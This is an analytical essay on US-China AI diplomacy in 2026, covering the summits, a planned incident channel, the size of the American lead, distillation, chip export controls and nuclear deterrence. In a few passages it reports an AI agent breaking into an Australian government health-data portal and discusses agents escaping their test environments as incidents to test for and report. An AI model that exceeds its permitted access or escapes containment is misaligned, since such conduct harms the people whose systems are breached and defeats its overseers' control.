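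China's armed forces have their own reasons to want better AI. The country's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and Chinese commanders, like American ones, would gain from faster planning and more capable drones. They would probably be as reluctant as the Pentagon to give up future models.

For the Communist Party, controlling AI is also a matter of regime security. In a September text that China's internet regulator published, State Security Minister Chen Yixin called AI a new arena of great-power rivalry and asked for a "security barrier" around it, 14ymedio reports. He wanted tighter supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure and applications.

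China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Beijing can therefore make companies submit to official checks, whereas the American government's testing of new models before release is voluntary. But the measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory may still train a stronger model and use it internally. The Chinese state could probably enforce a limit on AI development by its own companies, but these rules are not evidence that it wants to.

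According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set a condition before the September talks. It demanded proof, before any "substantive" discussion, that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules as Chinese companies. The talks went ahead three weeks later although Washington had passed no such rules, so the demand was either an opening bid or never the government's own position.

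### The summits of May, September and November

Trump and Xi first met in Beijing in May. The summit's best-documented result was a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. In June, China's Foreign Ministry announced a high-level meeting on AI governance for July in Shanghai. Spokesperson Mao Ning said AI was not the preserve of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). China was thus presenting itself as the champion of broad international rules before it agreed to separate talks with Washington.

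Those talks grew out of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI during economic consultations just before the September summit. Bessent, who took part for the United States, said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Both governments can discuss these dangers without giving up their own capabilities.

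Before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. In public, Xi instead said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He also proposed that they guard together against its misuse. Xi didn't ask for slower development, so the two positions were compatible, but Trump made it sound as though China wanted nothing to change.

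On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". The Chinese text, published a day later, refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI, but Beijing's English text kept "AI". The difference probably matters little for an alert about a runaway agent, but it would matter in a treaty on superintelligence, which would have to define that term.

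Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House document also left open which agencies would run the channel.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings, but warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

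Sharing a test is less risky than sharing a model, but it still carries some risk. If American evaluators explained how they check whether a model can write a working cyberweapon, Chinese laboratories could use the method to detect that ability before release, or to measure their progress towards acquiring it. The two sides might therefore begin with tests for loss of control, such as whether an agent tries to escape its test environment, because neither benefits from an agent that does.

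Six days after the speech, the United States announced its new restrictions on remote access to chips. Trump and Xi still met warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for what the Chinese account calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". That account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), gives no date for the plan. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to remove the friction it had introduced.

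The two governments described the discussion of AI differently. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions by itself. In Xinhua's much more general account, Xi called for cooperation against security risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account leaves unclear whether China made the promise Bessent described.

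Trump was also vague, saying that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Russian President Vladimir Putin, who joined them for a three-way meeting, said all three broadly agreed on the need to watch some uses of AI.

### What the summits left open

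The reported results of the three summits include no cap on training, no capability threshold and no right to inspect laboratories. Washington also did not offer to relax its chip controls, and Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that restrictions on advanced chips would continue.

On the day of the Shenzhen summit, the governments still had to settle the details of the channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. It is unclear whether the two governments have held a formal session of the dialogue since September. Both promised the "next exchange" by or in November, which suggests they counted the pre-summit talks as the first. Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but talks between presidents are not the same as a meeting of officials who know how to test a model.

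Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Straits Times reports that their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so trade is likely to take up much of their time. The promised action plan could include a commitment on AI, though neither leader has publicly proposed including a limit on AI development.

China can use its mineral exports as a bargaining chip. It is an important supplier of rare earths and of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. China had suspended its ban on exporting the last three to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that reimposing controls on rare earths would wreck the truce, so Beijing would do better to negotiate. China could offer secure mineral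 supplies in return for chips, but such a trade would not by itself slow AI development in either country and might even speed it up.

### Governments without a leading laboratory

Frontier models can harm countries that have no frontier laboratories. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health data. The planned channel would connect only Washington and Beijing, so a country in Australia's position would have to discover such an attack itself or hope that the company or the American government reported it.

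These countries also have little computing power of their own. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5 per cent. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. The paper proposes that democracies build more data centres together, to shift the balance towards democracies rather than to accelerate construction overall, and adopt common standards for reporting incidents. This could fit with a slowdown in training new models, though a government that has just paid for a data centre will want companies to use it.

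The countries that supply chipmaking technology have the strongest leverage. They include the Netherlands, home to ASML; Germany, home to Zeiss; Taiwan, home to TSMC; Japan, which supplies machines and materials; and South Korea, whose companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. Together they could make a halt very hard to evade, or they could refuse to take part and leave gaps in the controls. But their leverage works slowly. A Dutch export ban, for example, would reduce future chip production but would not stop a training run on chips already in a data centre. Using this leverage would also cost these countries sales, and several of them depend on the United States for their defence.

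Countries that can build data centres quickly have a different kind of influence over a slowdown. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their financial model, a one-year delay would move the United States from second to fifth place among ten countries, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If Washington tried to slow AI by delaying data centres at home, companies might build in those countries instead. The host countries could demand something in return for turning the companies away, though Washington could withhold the American-designed chips that the new sites would need.

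Hosts can also bargain with companies. In the same model, a year's delay costs a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States roughly $550 million over its lifetime. The paper therefore suggests offering faster approval to projects that invest in the grid or use clean energy. A government could add a safety condition, such as access for inspectors, but this would work only if other hosts did not offer the same speed without it. Hosting also has risks. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate project in the UAE.

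The European Union can influence AI companies through access to its market. Under its AI Act, companies that sell the most compute-intensive general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. These rules apply to American and Chinese companies too, but a company can keep a model out of Europe and still use it elsewhere to build the next one, so the EU has more power over deployment than over the speed of research.

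Britain's main asset is technical knowledge. Its AI Security Institute can test frontier models and has given Burnham grounds to call for global action, but it can't order an American laboratory to stop. British specialists could help design tests for an agreement, but Beijing might not accept them as neutral inspectors because Britain is a close American ally and signed the November declaration on protecting sensitive technologies.

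Many other countries are more worried about becoming dependent on the United States or China. The US government wants them to adopt American chips and models, while Xi offers open-source models and proposes a framework for AI governance among countries of the Global South. An open-source model gives a country some independence because the supplier cannot switch it off, but the country still needs chips to run it and has no guarantee that the next version will be free. Using several suppliers may protect a country better than choosing a side.

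These countries could see a limit agreed only by Washington and Beijing much as China sees Amodei's proposal, as an attempt by those ahead to stay ahead. Mao's statement that AI is not the preserve of major countries would then apply to China as well. Each of these countries has little power alone, but a worldwide halt requires most of them to enforce it at home. In return, they could ask for access to existing models, help with cyber defence or a vote on when the limit ends.

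### Delay, propaganda or useful contacts

Sceptics can say that China uses the talks to delay American action. Garcia Herrero thinks Beijing needs good relations with Trump to stop new export controls from escalating, which would give Xi a reason to keep talking whether or not he worried about AI. Both presidents can also use the talks to appear responsible, Xi by speaking about human control without limiting a Chinese laboratory, and Trump by pointing to a dialogue while refusing regulation.

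The record only partly supports the charge of delay. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, so the dialogue did not prevent this. The rules might have been even stricter without the dialogue, but nobody has shown this. As long as the United States keeps both its controls and its freedom to train AI models, waiting does little to weaken its position in the competition with China. The greater harm is to safety, if officials treat a channel for reporting accidents as a substitute for preventing them.

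Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow, VOA reports. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept permanent second place. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence and help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with how each country sees those risks and what it can do about them at home. Both men work for American institutions, and their views do not show what Chinese officials expect.

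Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says a working channel would require both countries to first make their major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it, and would probably have to appoint technical staff. The FRONTIER Act would create a national duty to report in the United States, but it has not become law.

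Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The distinction could be hard to apply in the first hours, when the victim may not know whether anyone ordered an attack. The victim would be more likely to believe the other government's explanation if earlier reports of smaller incidents had proved accurate.

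Triolo warns that the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. A report that explains how an agent escaped might also show a rival how to break into the laboratory. The first reports would probably describe what happened and which systems are in danger, but not how the model works. Inspectors would need far more detail to enforce a limit, but the reports would give officials in both countries practice in describing an AI incident in the same terms.

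The United States and China could name the officials who will run the channel and publish examples of reportable incidents without slowing any laboratory or revealing a model's design. If they have not done so some months after Miami, it will be harder to believe that the talks are preparation for a limit.

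## Would slowing down cost the United States its lead?

Amodei proposes slowing American development by less than the American lead over China, so his plan depends on how long that lead is and how it changes once the United States slows down. In an analysis of 3 December 2026, ChinaTalk concludes that with input limits the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it, even without an agreement with China. That conclusion depends on how far behind China is, how much of that gap comes from a shortage of compute, and how much Chinese laboratories catch up by following the leader.

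### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. It measures the American lead as the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Since 2023 that lead has averaged 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14.

A single comparison is much less precise than the average suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, almost the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April of that year, which puts it about seven and a half months behind. But Epoch's range of plausible scores for the DeepSeek model runs from 141 to 147. American models passed 141 around the start of 2025 and 147 in July, so the true gap could have been from about five months to almost a year.

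The figure is also backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that it is a separate question how long China will take to reach today's best American model, and that answering it requires forecasting chips, talent and the help that AI gives researchers. Laboratories release models only every few weeks or months, so the gap changes abruptly whenever either side releases one.

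Epoch can date only the models that companies release. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. A ChinaTalk analysis therefore suggests adding about two months to the American lead, but this is its author's personal estimate, and the analysis keeps six to seven months as its main figure.

Some lower estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. Most leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's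 *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on cyber tasks and put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports.

The gap between American and Chinese models may have begun to widen again since the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives an estimate of up to nine months, after new American measures against distillation and chip rental. On the Artificial Analysis index, another combined benchmark, the best American model scores 65 and the best Chinese model scores 47. Part of that difference comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse.

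### How much computing power each side has

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting the compute that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It calculates from the past relation between compute and capability that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, or about 3.25 months for each of the four doublings that make up the 16-fold difference.

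Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage over China in total AI compute at about 9 to 1. Much of a country's AI compute is outside its leading laboratories, so the ratio between laboratories could still be 16 to 1 if the top American laboratories hold a larger share of their country's compute than the Chinese ones do. But sources use these numbers loosely. 80,000 Hours gives 16 to 1 as the ratio between the two countries. Parrack gives a leading American laboratory only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which is unlikely to be the same comparison as the 16 to 1 figure.

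The ratio also depends on the date of the estimate. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, or about 5 to 1. American companies have added a great deal of compute since then. The largest ratio, about 50 to 1 according to 80,000 Hours, compares the AI computing power each country produces in a year. It overstates the American advantage in computing power available for use, because Chinese companies also buy and rent American chips.

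If each doubling is worth 3.25 months, the choice of ratio makes a large difference to the lead that compute alone should give:

| Ratio | What it compares | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Top laboratories, including rented compute | 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | Countries, 2026 | 10.3 months |
| 5.3 to 1 | Countries, 2025 | 7.8 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading laboratory on each side | 5.9 months |

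It is also uncertain how many months of lead a doubling provides. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which works out to 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage should put the United States 14 to 29 months ahead. The measured gap is about seven months, so if the rate is right, Chinese laboratories must be recovering much more of the lead than the Institute for Progress believes.

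### What followers gain from being behind

ChinaTalk calls this recovery "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind another rider. Drafting covers everything a follower gains from being behind, including published methods, cheaper data and theft. Its best-known form is distilling a competitor's model without permission. CNAS (2026) notes that developers also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

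Distillation is valuable because it lets a follower train on a leading model's successful answers without spending compute on the failed attempts. The leaders have no better model to copy, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half their compute on this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

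The Institute for Progress used DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that copying recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. That equals two doublings, so 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months is roughly the gap that Epoch measures. This match is encouraging but weak support, because ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce and the figures would not match if a doubling were worth a different number of months.

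Chinese developers distil on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to industry. This evidence doesn't show how much the data improved the resulting models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a stronger model's answers give reasoning training a good start, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as rather benign processing of existing data, which many different models could do.

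Followers also save money by learning what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and a competitor that learns which ones succeeded can skip many of the others. Secrecy delays followers only to a limited extent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Followers can also wait for specialised training data to become cheaper. ChinaTalk therefore thinks drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

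Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to defend against distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through overseas proxies.

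Hiding an American model's reasoning does least to prevent copying when the model is used for programming, because its actions and finished code remain visible. A Chinese laboratory can run the code to see whether it works before training on it. ChinaTalk finds that programming is where China has benefited most from following American models and where it comes closest to the United States. Programming is also the skill that AI most needs for research on its own successors.

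AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly to avoid trouble with Washington, but also because he thought distillation could narrow the gap without ever putting ByteDance ahead. If he is right, a laboratory that depends on copying the leader will slow down when the leader does.

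### What a slowdown would do to the gap

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits research inputs, for example by capping compute or the use of AI to automate research. Each further step in capability requires several times more compute, so a laboratory that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its progress.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from the Institute for Progress's 16-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese compute and assumes that American laboratories cut their research compute while Chinese ones keep theirs. A cut of one half would leave the American laboratories with eight times the Chinese compute, which is three doublings, or a lead of 9.75 months. A cut of three quarters would leave them with four times as much, or a lead of 6.5 months. How much of that lead remains depends on whether distillation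 always recovers 6.5 months or always recovers half of the lead from compute.

| American research compute | Lead from compute | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | About 4.9 months |
| Cut by three quarters | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

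The second assumption seems more plausible for deep cuts, because a follower has less to copy when the leader is only slightly ahead. Under either assumption, the lead would shrink gradually towards these values after the cut. By the same calculation, if defences against copying reduced the gain from distillation from 6.5 to 3.25 months, American laboratories could halve their research compute and still keep the present lead of 6.5 months.

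ChinaTalk's second case is holding models back for an extra six months, which would deprive Chinese laboratories of six months of new models to learn from. The best Chinese and American models on sale might then look closer in ability, while the gap between the best models in the laboratories stayed the same or grew. A delay would protect the lead better than a cut in compute, but it would slow only public access. American companies would also lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

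A government could combine a compute cap to slow research with a release delay to reduce what followers gain from that research. The delay would not stop followers from reading published research, hiring people who know the methods or stealing the unreleased models.

### Why compute may matter more than months

Parrack argues that the United States can give up some months of its lead because its real advantage is compute. By his estimate, 3.5 times the compute makes a laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good AI assistance. Research speed therefore grows roughly as the square root of compute. A laboratory with twice its rival's compute would work about 1.4 times as fast, so in a year it could gain about five months on a rival that started level. He thinks the United States could use up its lead on safety and security, then rebuild it while using only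 part of its compute for research. Chinese laboratories would copy some of those gains, so rebuilding would take longer than his ratio implies.

The rest of the compute could run existing models. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many of them. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left for deployment, 17 times as much as China. Parrack would use the surplus in the economy and the armed forces, with several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

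This argument is strongest when the models on each side are similar. Nine copies of an older model may all miss a security flaw that one copy of a better model finds. If that is the main danger, extra compute does not fully replace a lead measured in months.

Parrack adds that racing can also cause delays. OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If slower work would have prevented these, pacing would lose less time than calculated. That is possible, but nobody has compared a paced laboratory with one running at full speed.

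### Self-improving AI and theft

The figure of 3.25 months per doubling comes from a period when people did most AI research. If AI systems did nearly all of it, extra compute would also provide extra researchers, and each month of the lead would matter more. A compute cap might still leave the United States safely ahead. By the Institute for Progress's ratio, top American laboratories would have four times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts even after cutting their own by three-quarters. A ban on automated research is riskier, because a Chinese laboratory that ignored it could speed up in a way its American competitors could not. The danger would be greatest if a party to an agreement secretly violated it.

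Theft could erase the US lead. A rival that stole the best model's weights would catch up, however much compute each side had, though it would still need chips to run many copies and to train a successor. Citing a 2024 RAND report, Parrack thinks the laboratories are not on course to withstand theft by a determined state. He thinks slowing down would give them time to improve their security, but they would have to use the time for that.

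### Export controls and the supply of Chinese chips

These calculations also assume that Chinese laboratories' compute stays constant. Each doubling of Chinese compute would shorten the American lead by about 3.25 months, and each halving would lengthen it by the same amount. So halving Chinese compute could offset a halving of American research compute.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It works with the Dutch government to keep ASML's best chipmaking machines out of China, and since December 2024 it has banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of this year's AI chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gets fewer usable chips from each batch than its foreign competitors do, and its chips perform worse. AI Futures Project's *Why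 America Wins* expects SMIC to need many years to catch up fully.

China still gets most of its AI compute from American chips, and 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027. Losing all of those chips would leave China with about a third of its compute, which would add about five months to the American lead at the same rate. Actual controls would achieve less, because the chips reach Chinese companies through several channels.

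Legal sales are one way China can get advanced American chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department then began to consider applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers for domestic use, outside laboratories must test the chips in the United States, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff as the chips pass through the country.

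Licensing data that a House committee released in November show approvals for nearly 880,000 AI chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Of these, 272,000 had been approved by May for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Tencent was already on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military when it received permission for 150,000 chips, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

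Beijing kept many of the chips out of mainland China. It requires its own import licences, and James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese companies must keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them to China but gave no reason. China evidently wants to protect its own chipmakers, even if its laboratories have less compute for now.

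Chinese companies have also bought more than a million gaming cards this year that fall just below the export limits, and some companies obtain smuggled chips. But 80,000 Hours considers rental the biggest channel. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Until November, American rules did not stop such rentals.

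The new rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give companies based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that share workloads count as one. A company might therefore rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, but it could not legally link them to train one large model without a licence.

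The rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days, or by mid-February 2027. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption for recipients with American headquarters that report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

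How much the rule reduces Chinese compute will depend on enforcement. Officials may still grant licences case by case, and data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Earlier enforcement had some effect. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, has delayed releases because it lacks chips and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. However, DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and controls that reduce Chinese compute now may increase demand for Chinese chips later.

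### How much of a lead would be enough

Washington may not believe it can safely slow down, even if measurements show its lead is growing. Qian argues that no lead will feel sufficient, because the fear of losing to China does not come mainly from benchmarks. When China's models are clearly behind, people point to its engineers, electricity or data, or to its success in selling and using AI.

Qian concludes that China's advantages in electricity, talent and data would not let it overtake the United States during a slowdown, and she thinks many people who fear this confuse resources with results. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still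 worked at one in 2025. Chinese companies may have plenty of raw data, but laboratories increasingly need specialised data for post-training, and China's suppliers of that data are less developed.

A common reply is that adoption matters more than benchmark scores. In 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called global adoption "the far more relevant figure", according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. The evidence on adoption is mixed. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese. But China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. ChatGPT also has more than twice as many users in a week as ByteDance's chatbot has in a month.

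People draw opposite conclusions from this reply. Some say that if China is better at putting AI to use, the United States must not give up its one clear advantage, the best models. But a cap on research compute would leave American companies free to deploy the models they already have, and they could use the spare chips to do it. If putting AI to use decides the contest, such a cap would hurt the United States less than the gap in months implies. Delaying the release of new models would do more harm, because it would directly limit use.

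The lead a government needs depends on what it plans to do with the time. If it wants to repair software before a rival has an equally good hacking model, the lead has to be longer than hospitals, banks and power companies take to install the repairs. If it wants Amodei's extra year or two for alignment, even a nine-month lead is too short.

### What data would settle the question

The most useful missing record is the date each laboratory finishes a model, which would replace Epoch's release dates. Embedded evaluators could collect these dates in the United States, but someone would have to do the same in China. A fair compute ratio also requires each laboratory's total compute, including rented chips, and how much of it goes to research and how much to serving customers. The new rule's checks on data centre customers should produce some of this information, though companies may keep it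 confidential.

A laboratory could measure the effect of distillation by training two large models with the same compute, only one of them on a stronger model's answers, and comparing them. Outsiders can also watch what happens as the new defences take effect. If distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress believes, Chinese models should fall further behind in mathematics, where American companies can hide the reasoning, than in programming, where much of the work stays visible. Laboratories that relied heavily on distillation should also lose more ground than ByteDance, if it has kept to its ban. These comparisons are needed because the rental rule arrived within weeks of the new defences, and either could have caused a wider gap.

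The progress lost by slowing down is harder to observe, since no American laboratory has yet worked under a lasting cap. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model offers a small test. If the company published how much research it completed during the delay and how its next model compared with the trend, others could check whether the delay set the company back by the full six weeks.

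## Could an AI lead undermine nuclear deterrence?

Falling behind in AI is much less dangerous for a country that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, an ability called second-strike capability. An attacker would lose cities however good its AI was. If a lead in AI could take that ability away, the lagging country would depend on the leader's goodwill, and Aschenbrenner would be right that the leader could dominate even a nuclear-armed state.

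Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that an AI lead is unlikely to undermine nuclear deterrence unless AI advances very suddenly. They told 80,000 Hours that a confrontation between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give up anything it considers vital.

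Nuclear deterrence protects only a state's vital interests. A state is very unlikely to risk its own destruction over a lost export market, so a China that lagged in AI could lose a great deal of trade and influence and still be safe from conquest. Countries without nuclear weapons lack this protection unless an ally provides it.

Lalwani describes three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, in what strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

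### The arsenals an attacker would face

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. The American figures below come from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). The Russian figures come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and exclude about 1,020 retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

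| | Usable warheads | Deployed | In storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 3,700 | About 1,770 | About 1,930 |
| Russia | About 4,400 | About 1,800 | About 2,600 |
| China | About 620 | Perhaps up to 34 | The rest |

A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of each rival's warheads would leave Russia with about 220 and China with only about 31. China's force is also more exposed than its size suggests, because China normally stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles. A surprise attack on the storage sites might destroy many warheads before crews could load them. In a crisis, China would presumably disperse the warheads before an attack.

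Experts disagree about whether a nuclear first strike is useful if some of the rival's warheads survive. Winter-Levy says most academics think a strike that misses even a tenth of them is useless, because that tenth would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long been based on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A president who accepted this view might see some value in an AI that improved a first strike without perfecting it.

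No treaty has limited these forces since February 2026, when New START, a 2010 agreement that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired. In its last declaration under the treaty, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 strategic warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. The two countries stopped publishing such data in 2023, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* notes. Outside estimates have therefore become less certain at a time when both countries are free to expand their arsenals.

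The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) expects Russia and the United States to deploy more warheads. Russia can put more on each missile, and the United States can load stored warheads onto existing launchers, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Even if China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country has now.

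### A fear older than frontier AI

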